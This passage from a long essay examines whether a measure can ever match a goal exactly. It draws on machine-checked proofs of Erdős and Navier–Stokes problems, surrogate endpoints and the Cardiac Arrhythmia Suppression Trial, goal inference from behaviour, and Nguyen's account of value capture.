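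The loose wording affected how the first proof was judged. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof he had obtained from two AI systems. It settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that version, and mathematicians on the website's forum counted it as a partial result. They then agreed on what the problem should be, and the same systems proved the agreed version on 6 January.

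Most misstatements arise in the translation into Lean. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 of them. In almost half, the formal version misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. In just over a third, its author had overlooked a detail of how Lean represents things. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zero coefficients beyond its highest power, so no polynomial could satisfy it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports similar mistakes in a collection of competition problems. A missing pair of parentheses made one problem unprovable, and three extra assumptions made another easier than the original.

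Reviewers can miss such mistakes. In an audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, the maintainers found 14 that did not faithfully express their source. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the original, four were unprovable, and three were weaker.

### What makes an exact match possible

All these matches depend on a closed set of options. The rules of chess forbid secretly moving a rook, and the Brier score works for forecasts that cannot affect the weather. The train's equations do not include a driver who can brake, and the kernel rejects any step that is not a valid inference. The officials in Hanoi had no comparable control over how residents obtained tails.

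In games and formal proofs, people define the goal in the same terms as the measure. Winning at chess depends only on the moves and the rules, and formal proof depends only on the axioms and the rules of inference. A train's speed is not part of a position reading, but a known equation connects the two. Honest forecasting is a weaker fit because the Brier formula includes the forecaster's report and the outcome but not her belief. She makes the connection herself when she uses her belief to work out which report is best.

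Checking must be complete as well. A proof of a million steps fails if one step is wrong, and a kernel that checked only 1,000 steps at random would miss a single error 99.9% of the time. The rank condition also tests completeness by showing whether the readings leave any part of the state undetermined. The Brier score again differs, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the score never verifies that they did. One rainy day cannot confirm that a forecaster believed the chance of rain was 70%.

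A measure will always match the goal if it is accurate, uses the same terms as the goal, and checks every available option completely. A measure can match the goal by a looser standard without meeting all of these conditions, as in honest forecasting. Potential-based shaping and giving an agent the whole outcome produce an exact match more directly, by making the goal itself part of the reward.

### Whether the gap only moves

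A sceptic could reply that in each of these cases the measure matches an immediate goal but not the larger goal behind it. People play racquetball to stay healthy, ask for forecasts to make good decisions, and seek proofs to understand something.

A recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, considerably strengthens this objection. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that it can, and a version of the proof in Lean. The formal statement came from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so OpenAI had not tailored it to the proof. The statement was also faithful to the institute's official wording, which allows an external force to act on the fluid.

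But most specialists had been thinking of a fluid without such a force, according to Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told him. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) then proved that a flow of the kind OpenAI constructed cannot break down in this way if the force is analytic in space, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. The simplest such case is no force. OpenAI's proof therefore met the official criterion exactly but left open the question that had interested most specialists.

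The objection is a good reason not to mistake an exact measure of a narrow goal for an exact measure of the wider aims behind it. But it does not show that no measure can ever match a terminal value, because some people hold the narrow goal for its own sake. Nguyen's achievement players include people who want to win for the sake of winning, and a logician may just want to know whether a statement follows from certain axioms. A sceptic could insist that these people must want something further, but if that were true of every goal, there would be no terminal values for a measure to fall short of.

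Some of these cases are better counterexamples than others. Checkmate is the weakest, because the measure and the goal are the same thing under two names. A train's speed and a forecaster's belief are better, because they exist whether or not anyone measures them, but the speed can be recovered exactly only without noise, and the scoring rule favours honesty only on average. Machine-checked proof has neither weakness, because whether a statement follows from the axioms does not depend on any particular program, and a sound kernel never accepts an invalid proof.

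Moving the gap can also make it smaller. Someone who doubts an ordinary proof has to check all of it, which can take months, but a reader who trusts the kernel has to check only the formal statement and the definitions it relies on. The statement is often just a few lines long, though the definitions can be extensive and contain mistakes. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* test definitions or develop the basic theory around them.

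## How anyone could know that a measure is exact

A measure can match a goal exactly without anyone knowing it. Suppose a planner cares equally about happiness and beauty but has never worked this out, and guesses that a score should give them equal weight. The planner has found an exact measure by luck. To verify the match, the planner would have to compare the score with the goal itself or prove that the two must agree.

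A suitable measure may also exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Skalse and colleagues proved that some unhackable measure exists for any finite set of policies, but their proof is little help to someone who has to write one without knowing the goal. Machine-checked proofs avoid most of these difficulties because the measure matches the goal by construction, but for most goals people have to rely on evidence. The most developed attempt to collect such evidence comes from medicine.

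### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criterion

A trial that tests whether a drug prolongs life can take many years, so medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an outcome they can observe sooner or more easily than the true endpoint they care about. For example, they may record whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives.

Researchers once accepted a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the true endpoint. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter definition. Under this definition, a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint.

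To turn this into something researchers could check, Prentice required that patients with the same surrogate history have the same death rate whichever treatment they receive. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single follow-up date. Let p(s | x) be the share of patients on treatment x who have surrogate result s, and d(s, x) the death rate among them. The overall death rate is then

D(x) = Σ d(s, x) p(s | x),

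summed over all surrogate results. Prentice's criterion is that d(s, x) does not depend on x. A treatment can then change the overall death rate only by changing how many patients have each surrogate result. If it has no effect on the surrogate, it has no effect on deaths.

This is why the whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours but also poisons some patients. Among patients whose tumours shrank equally, those on the drug will have a higher death rate, so d(s, x) depends on x and the criterion fails. Prentice also required the death rate to vary with the surrogate, since otherwise a change in the surrogate would not predict a change in survival.

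A surrogate that meets the criterion is still far from giving the same values as the true endpoint. It shows whether a treatment has an effect on deaths, but not how large the effect is. Prentice considered requiring quantitative information too, but thought a qualitative criterion would be much easier to apply.

Even this limited match is hard to achieve. Prentice discussed a plan to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that other cancers were rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer had the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of statistical methods, calls Prentice's standard "very high, and probably unrealistic".

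A surrogate can also be valid for one treatment and not for another. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could show whether a lesson about the dangers of tobacco helps prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent the disease.

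Data can refute the criterion but cannot prove that it holds exactly. If a trial finds no difference in death rates between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate result, the true difference may be zero or too small for the trial to detect. The check also requires data on deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who often have premature heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, hoping to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987, tested whether the drugs did so.

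According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the evidence on one of the drugs, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators first gave the drugs openly to find out which patients responded, according to the registry entry on Veeva. Only those who responded entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

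In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The table shows the deaths over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes other than the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

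NEJM Journal Watch described the difference in total deaths, 8.3% versus 3.5%, as highly significant. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when that part also ended because of excess deaths.

This result is especially strong evidence against the surrogate because the drugs had suppressed premature beats in everyone in the main part of the trial. The deaths therefore can't be blamed on a failure to do so, and the drugs must have harmed patients in some other way. The investigators could not explain how at the time, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* attributes deaths to dangerous rhythms that the drugs provoked.

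Evidence against a surrogate also has limits, because a surrogate that fails for patients recovering from a heart attack may not fail for others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to many heart conditions that the trial had not studied.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a beneficial surrogate but worsens the outcome. This can happen even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example that Chen and colleagues constructed with heart drugs in mind.

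Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are fragile and 700 are robust, but no one can tell which are which. A regular heartbeat is vital to fragile patients and makes almost no difference to robust ones.

| | Fragile (300) | Robust (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with a regular heartbeat | 98% | 99% |
| Survival with an irregular heartbeat | 0% | 98% |

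The drug raises the number of patients with a regular heartbeat from 308 to 930. Giving everyone a regular heartbeat instead of an irregular one would raise survival by 30 percentage points. Yet the drug reduces the number of survivors from 974 to 925. It corrects the heartbeat of nearly all the robust patients, which saves about seven of them, but disrupts the heartbeat of 57 fragile patients, 56 of whom die as a result.

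Prentice's criterion would reveal the problem in this example. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, about 97% survive without the drug but only 10% with it, because the drug leaves mainly fragile patients in that group. But researchers who recorded only heartbeats would not have these survival rates.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions from Parast and colleagues that together rule out the paradox. Patients with better surrogate results must tend to have better outcomes, the treatment must shift surrogate results upwards, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate result. The example meets the first two but fails the third, which is the only one that requires outcomes for treated patients to check.

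Yin and colleagues found a test that does not need those outcomes. It uses surrogate results from both groups, survival data for untreated patients, and the average effect of the surrogate on survival, which researchers might know from earlier work. If the treatment works only through the surrogate, one way to exclude the paradox is to show that this average effect is greater than

P(irregular, treated) + P(regular and survives, untreated).

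In the example, the threshold is 0.07 + 0.302 = 0.372. The actual effect is 0.301, so the test correctly gives no guarantee. The other version of the test sets a higher threshold, 0.624. A surrogate that is only beneficial on average is therefore not good enough. The test also assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and the surrogate data alone cannot establish that.

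Even full trial data leave a gap, because no patient is both treated and untreated. A trial may show that a drug shrinks some tumours and prolongs some lives without showing whether the same patients benefit in both ways. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a wide range of ways in which the two effects could be paired, then chooses the use of the surrogate that performs best in the worst case. If the data are compatible with a surrogate that points the wrong way for individual patients, the method gives it little or no weight. This is a sensible precaution, but it only sets a lower limit on how useful the surrogate is and does not prove that the surrogate matches the outcome.

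### How well accepted surrogates predict survival

Researchers now usually judge a surrogate using many trials. For each trial, they compare the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on survival. They then calculate R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects account for. An R² of 1 would mean the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicted the effect on survival in those trials.

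*Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in randomized clinical trials testing antibody-drug conjugates* (2025) examined 25 trials, with 11,729 patients, of cancer drugs that use an antibody to carry a toxin to tumour cells. The R² with overall survival was 0.79 for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, but only 0.47 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Stebbing (2025), in *The Relationship Between Response Rate and Survival Benefits in Randomized Immunotherapy Studies*, analysed 55 trials and also found that tumour shrinkage only weakly predicted survival.

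For breast cancer, *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* tested a surrogate that follows patients until their cancer has progressed a second time. Its correlation with survival was 0.71, which gives an R² of only 0.51. Because there were few trials, the correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.20 to 0.89.

A surrogate used in bladder cancer, the time until the cancer spreads to distant parts of the body or the patient dies, has performed better. In trials of cisplatin-based chemotherapy added to the main treatment, its R² was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.

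Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the confidence interval for its correlation is at least 0.85, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. The bladder cancer surrogate just meets this standard, at 0.86, but progression-free survival in the trials of antibody-drug conjugates falls short, at 0.81, even though the researchers called it robust. Both surrogates count deaths as well as signs of disease, which raises their correlations because deaths are part of what they are meant to predict. Even the institute's standard allows a surrogate to leave more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

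Many surrogates in use have much less support. FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (2024) describes a study by Joshua Wallach and colleagues of 37 markers that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for chronic diseases other than cancer. They found that 22 lacked support from meta-analyses, which pool results from several trials. Companies that win early approval for a cancer drug based on a surrogate have to confirm the benefit later, but ecancer reports that nearly half of the drugs approved this way between 1992 and 2020 still lacked follow-up studies.

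However, a single trial that finds an effect on a surrogate but not on the outcome it stands for is weak evidence against the surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which the number of advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for deaths. The trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancers but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths, so at least 39% of them would find a significant effect on advanced cancers but not on deaths.

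### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Cancer researchers at least know that they want patients to live longer, but someone who wants to serve another person's goals may first have to work out what those goals are, often by watching what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine those goals, even if the observer can predict every action the person will ever take.

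A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her policy π can rule out only those pairs (p, R) for which p(R) differs from π. But for any reward function, some planner produces π. The simplest one ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

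A chess player who loses most of her games may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. She may also want nothing and move out of habit, or want to make exactly the moves she makes, in which case she never errs. Watching more games would not show which explanation is right, because each can account for any move she makes in any position. An observer who picks the wrong explanation could serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that whatever the observer does on her behalf, the loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

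When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding "she wants nothing and always does this" or "she wants to do exactly this" to the policy takes only a few more instructions, so these empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

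A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, which they support by noting that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes.

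They also show that reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds little to the program's length. They conclude that simplicity "fails to distinguish" a person's goals from their opposite, which is a slight overstatement. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability and the reversal takes ten bits, the reversed goal is about 1,000 times less likely than the original. But the same rule favours the empty explanations over a realistic one, perhaps by a much larger factor, so it still can't be used to infer the person's goals.

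One reply is that nobody interprets other people's behaviour with so few assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which they did not get from observing behaviour alone.

A common assumption in machine learning is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value to them. If someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, tea must be worth 1 more than coffee to them, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73. This rules out the possibility that they hate tea and choose badly, but it also treats repeated mistakes as preferences. If an addict who wants to quit gives in 95% of the time, the formula implies that the drug is worth about 3 more to them than abstaining, which is close to the view of addiction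 that Becker and Murphy defended.

Ordinary assumptions about people are therefore enough to reject absurd goals, but probably not to identify a goal exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. Two observers with slightly different assumptions will infer slightly different goals from the same behaviour, and they can't tell from that behaviour which of them is right.

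### The regress of checks

To find out whether a measure matches a goal, someone has to compare it with something else. Trial investigators, for example, check heart rhythm against deaths. But deaths are also only a measure of what patients want, since many would give up some months of life to avoid severe pain. A researcher could check survival against questionnaires about quality of life, but would then need a way to check the questionnaires. On internet forums this argument is known as "recursive Goodhart". Its proponents say that when people write down a proxy and a "true goal", they have usually written down two proxies, one better than the other.

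The regress concerns what people can know, so it does not rule out exact measures. A turnstile can count every visitor correctly even if no one has checked it. The argument also assumes that there is a definite goal to measure, which some of its proponents doubt.

The regress also doesn't prevent people from discovering that a measure is bad. The heart trial showed that suppressing premature beats was a poor guide to patients' welfare, and people could accept this without believing that survival was all patients cared about. A check can expose a large error if it is merely better than the measure, but it must be exact to show that the measure is exact.

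People can still become more confident that a measure is exact without reaching certainty. If a flawed measure has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But if all three checks overlook the same flaw, passing the second and third gives no further evidence that the measure lacks it. The investigators could have checked heart rhythm with ten different machines and still learned nothing about deaths.

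A check need not fail in the same way as the measure it tests, although proponents of the regress sometimes suggest that each one will. People have a reason to corrupt a measure only if they gain from scoring well on it. At Fort Benning, hunters earned money for pigs' tails but nothing for changing Holtfreter's estimate of the pig population. His estimate was inexact, but the hunters had no reason to corrupt it.

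A check can lose this protection if people use it to choose between measures. Suppose a regulator tries 100 flawed measures, each with a 5% chance of passing a check by luck. About five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. If the regulator keeps trying new measures until one passes, passing is very weak evidence that the measure is sound. Keeping a check separate from rewards and selection therefore stops it from getting worse, but does not make it exact.

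For some values, the chain of checks may end in direct awareness, which philosophers call "acquaintance." A person with a toothache can tell without an instrument whether the pain has stopped. If her goal is to relieve pain she is feeling now, she can compare a measure, such as the dose of a painkiller, with the goal itself.

This is the best answer to the claim that every check is just another measure, but it covers very few goals. Someone in pain may be unsure whether the pain is slightly worse than a minute ago, and her memory of last week's pain is itself a measure. She cannot feel anyone else's pain. Many terminal values are not feelings, and some concern things the person will never experience. A mother who wants her children to be happy after her death cannot check whether they are.

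## When the goal changes to fit the measure

A person can also make a measure and a goal agree by changing the goal, which removes the need to check one against the other. The planner who valued happiness and beauty equally, but maximised only happiness, ended up 2.39 points short of the best possible state. If she stops caring about beauty, the shortfall disappears, although the city is as ugly as before. Her measure now gives every option the same value as her goal does, which is the strictest kind of match.

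Most people would reject this solution because nothing has improved by the planner's earlier values. But people often come to want what they measure, and it isn't always clear that they are wrong to do so.

### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who went on a long European holiday with one of Nguyen's relatives. The couple wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was just clearer than their other values, none of which came with a score.

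He calls this value capture. It happens when a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and encounters an explicit, usually simpler version of one of them in their surroundings. That version then comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to their own circumstances.

Using a measure doesn't have to lead to capture. Someone who feels stiff after years at a laptop may aim for a number of steps each day, ask herself after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. A subtler form of capture is what Nguyen calls application capture. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth and wisdom, but judge each of his articles by how often others cite it. His stated goal hasn't changed, but he now chooses what to write based on citation counts.

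Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants had to think about what they wanted, because they were choosing between schools with different missions, such as academic research or serving the local community. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. Some had a practical reason to want this, because employers also look at the rankings. Schools had a practical reason to pursue a higher rank too, because they lost donations and applicants when their rank fell. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show a change in values.

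The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer case. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments became very keen to improve their rank even though no concrete reward depended on it. They largely ignored the accompanying report, which warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Even here, some governments may have wanted the prestige.

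Nguyen expanded the idea in a 2026 book, which opens with his own case. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he became so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left philosophy after ten years. He then stopped pursuing journal rankings and followed his curiosity.

He gives several reasons why people adopt an institution's measures as their own. Numbers are familiar and easy to grasp, and people tend to trust what they grasp easily. A clear score also spares them from weighing conflicting values and makes their choices easy to justify to others. Porchlight Books' *Objectivity Laundering*, an essay linked to the book, compares the process to money laundering. Someone makes a debatable choice about what counts as success, and precise calculations then hide that there was a choice.

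### Whether simple values are worth their cost

It is harder to say what is wrong with value capture, since many people choose it. People who buy a Fitbit often hope it will change what motivates them, and if it helps them overcome weakness of will, it arguably makes them more autonomous. The problem also can't be that the values come from outside, because people get many of their values from parents, friends and culture.

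Nguyen answers that captured values fit badly. After a friend introduced him to jazz, he worked out for himself what he loved in the music, whereas Fitbit wearers can't adjust how the device counts steps.

Nguyen thinks the bad fit is built into institutional measures, because a large organisation needs measures that people with little shared background can apply in the same way. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The hide, an old English unit of land, was the amount that would support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, so only local people could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but ten acres may or may not feed a family. Nguyen concludes that what makes a measure useful to an institution makes it a poor value for a person or a small community.

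The obvious objection is that people need simple shared values to act together. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that managing without numerical measures becomes less feasible as a system grows. He also asks how people can claim to care about who gets into university if they never measure it.

Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks clear common targets are worth their drawbacks for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He gives a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, where humanities staff agreed to press for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to include creativity, but the staff had no way to track it over the years as their representatives changed. They chose these targets themselves, and left out creativity because they had to agree on something everyone could count.

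His solution is "value federalism", in which large groups share simple values for tasks that need coordination, while smaller groups and individuals keep their own values for everything else, much as a federal state leaves some laws to its cities. This reply is sensible, but it makes his conclusion modest. He shows that capture has a drawback people tend to overlook, and leaves open how often the benefits outweigh it.

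### Goal displacement and surrogation

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in 1940. Organisations train officials to follow rules strictly, because this makes the organisation reliable, and they promote those who do. In time, officials may follow a rule even when doing so defeats its purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

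One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen could not become a citizen because he had not lived in the country for five continuous years. He had been away on Byrd's expedition, on a ship that flew the American flag. The residence rule was presumably a measure of attachment to the country, and in his case it was badly wrong. But the ruling doesn't show what the officials wanted, because an official who privately thought it absurd but feared a reprimand would have made the same decision.

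Experiments by the accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler help to tell these explanations apart. The researchers call it surrogation when managers lose sight of what a measure stands for and act as if the measure were the thing itself. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may start to treat the score on a satisfaction survey as satisfaction.

In research published in 2012, the three compared people whose pay depended on a measure of a company's strategy with people whose pay did not. They also compared pay based on one measure with pay based on several. They then tested whether people chose the option with the best score even when it worked against the strategy.

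People tended to favour the measure, and more strongly when their pay depended on it. Basing pay on several measures of the same strategy, instead of one, weakened this effect. But the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when people had to give up money to maximise the measure, so wanting the bonus can't fully explain it.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler explain this by attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. It is hard to judge whether customers are satisfied but easy to look up the survey score. In their second study, in 2013, they found that managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation, but taking part in discussions about it didn't seem to have the same effect. In 2021, Paul Black, Tayler and two colleagues found that surrogation can occur when managers see a measure,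 even with no pay attached. Surrogation therefore does not require pay, although the form of pay affects how strong it is.

These experiments are good evidence that people confuse measures with goals, and weaker evidence that they come to want the measures for their own sake. A manager who mistakes a survey score for satisfaction still wants satisfied customers, and might change course if someone pointed out the mistake. An applicant who wants to attend the top-ranked law school because of its rank has not made this mistake, since the rank itself is the goal.

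### Measures that become goals in their own right

In a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that measures can become goals without any confusion. Natural selection is too slow to set goals within a lifetime, so people's goals have to be based on patterns of reward. These patterns can depart from evolutionary success, as when birth control improves people's lives but leaves them with fewer children. Once a belief is rewarding in itself, it no longer has to predict anything. For example, someone may treasure a painting because of the story that Matisse painted it. Ainslie compares such measures to paper money, which keeps its value without backing as long as there isn't too much of it.

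On this view, addictions and ordinary goals come from the same process, and only their course over time distinguishes them. A goal is an objective that survives temporary preferences. Suppose that a reward of size A is worth A/(1 + D) to someone who has to wait D days for it, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A drinker can have a drink worth 5, or stay sober and enjoy a benefit worth 10 three days later. Ten days before the drink, the two are worth

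5/11 ≈ 0.45 and 10/14 ≈ 0.71,

so she prefers to stay sober. When the drink is in front of her, it is worth 5 and the later benefit only 10/4 = 2.5. Her preference reverses two days before the drink. Because her preference for drinking is only temporary, Ainslie would call the drink a "hijacker" and not a goal.

Ainslie's test is useful for recognising an addiction, but it conflicts with Nguyen's account when capture lasts. By that test, a couple who put steps before opera for the rest of their lives, without regret, have simply acquired a new goal. Nguyen could reply that a stable value may still suit them badly.

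### Goals that people are still working out

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that a goal is something definite that a measure either copies or replaces, as this report has assumed so far. In a 1939 book on valuation, he argued that people cannot sensibly judge an end apart from the means of reaching it. He recalled Charles Lamb's comic story in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get more pork. Anyone who considers what a house costs will change the goal to pork cooked another way.

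In his more serious example, Dewey argued that doctors form their idea of health from what examinations reveal about patients' troubles and how to overcome them, rather than starting with a complete idea of health and working out treatments from it. Before doctors could measure blood pressure, for example, nobody could have counted a normal reading as part of being healthy.

The philosopher Henry Richardson gave a more exact account in 1994. He argued that people can reason about final ends, the things they want for their own sake, by specifying them. This means adding details, such as how, when or for whom, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. For example, a school could specify "a good education" as one that teaches pupils to weigh evidence. Richardson considered a specification good if it made a person's ends fit together better.

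A measure can take part in this process. Suppose a school wants its pupils to gain knowledge, k, and skill in reasoning, r, but has never decided how much of one is worth how much of the other. Its preferences are incomplete. It definitely prefers one result to another only if the first is better in one respect and no worse in the other. Every measure of the form

wk + (1 − w)r, with w between 0 and 1,

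preserves all of these preferences. If the staff try out several weights and settle on w = 0.4, their measure does not copy an earlier weight, because there was none. It matches the more specific goal exactly.

Setting w to 1, by contrast, would remove reasoning from the measure. Two results with the same knowledge would then score equally even if one showed much better reasoning, although the school already wanted better reasoning to count. A measure helps to settle a goal if it is used only for questions the goal left open, but it starts to replace the goal when its scores override preferences that were already settled.

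*Public Value*, a report on measuring what governments achieve, similarly recommends using measures to "enhance rather than replace conversations about priorities and decisions". But people may have less freedom to choose a measure than this suggests. Many philosophers think that when designing a measure involves value judgments, the designers should follow the values of the people it affects. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, replies that they have not shown that successful measurement leaves enough room for this. If he is right, a community may find that nobody can make its preferred measure work.

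### Better and worse revisions

Dewey's kind of revision can go further than specification, because people may learn that part of a goal was not worth having. They then need a way to tell good revisions from bad ones, or every case of value capture could pass for learning.

Nguyen borrows a test from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out goals and learn from living by them. Interest is evidence that a goal suits someone, and boredom is evidence that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable and exhausted. He began to look for elegant climbs instead and tried to do them as delicately as possible, and his trips left him happy and restored.

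This evidence can mislead. Nguyen says that clear scores are pleasant because they simplify values, and that someone whose values have been captured can be energetic and wholehearted. Someone who feels absorbed in a goal may therefore have found one that suits her, or only one that is easy to follow. Richardson's test has a similar weakness when used alone, because a person can also remove all conflict between ends by giving up every end but one.

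People can still combine the tests and ask what a revision gave up. Nguyen's change of goal made him enjoy climbing more and notice details he had missed. The couple on holiday gave up evenings with a friend to get more steps and, if Nguyen's guess is right, never considered whether that was worth it. This is enough to tell some good revisions from some bad ones, though it doesn't give revisions an exact score.

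### Peahens and the choice of goal

An observer can also redescribe a system's goal so that nothing seems to have failed. In an example from John and colleagues, peahens choose the males with the most impressive tails, even though these tails make the males less healthy. The biologist Peter Nonacs objects that a peahen's true goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens, and that a large, bright tail is an accurate guide to that.

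Suppose 80% of plain sons survive to breed and father 4 chicks each, while only 50% of bright sons survive but father 10 each. Plain sons are healthier, but each bright son gives his mother an average of 5 grandchildren, compared with 3.2 for each plain son. But once every male is bright, none has an advantage, and more of them die than if all were plain.

John and colleagues accept that Nonacs's description is valid, and agree that one can always find some goal under which a measure has not failed. But they deny that there is a single correct goal. They imagine a second island, where predators catch any peacock with an above-average tail. The birds there would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average. Looking only at what benefits each peahen would hide this difference. They acknowledge, however, that biologists dispute whether "the good of the population" is a goal at all.

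As with the thermostat, an observer can make any match perfect by naming the measure itself as the goal. The observer can also name a goal that the measure does not match, such as making the score as low as possible. If any goal is allowed, every measure matches some goal perfectly, and it is true but uninformative to say that it fails to match others. To make a useful comparison, people have to identify the goal on other grounds.

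Another commentator, Jonathan Bartlett, recommends a rule for doing this, taken from Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich. A process is directed at a goal if the system must spend energy to achieve it and achieving it helps keep the system going. By this rule, pumping blood is a goal of the heart, but making a thumping noise is not. The rule works less well for people, who can want things that do nothing to keep them alive.

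Evolutionary biologists have good reasons to count descendants, so Nonacs did not invent his goal to defend the peahen's choice. Redescribing the goal removes the proxy failure, because pursuing bright tails no longer works against the goal. But the tail remains an inexact measure. Predators and disease also affect how many chicks a male fathers, so some plain sons will do better than some bright ones.

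### If people have no unique true values

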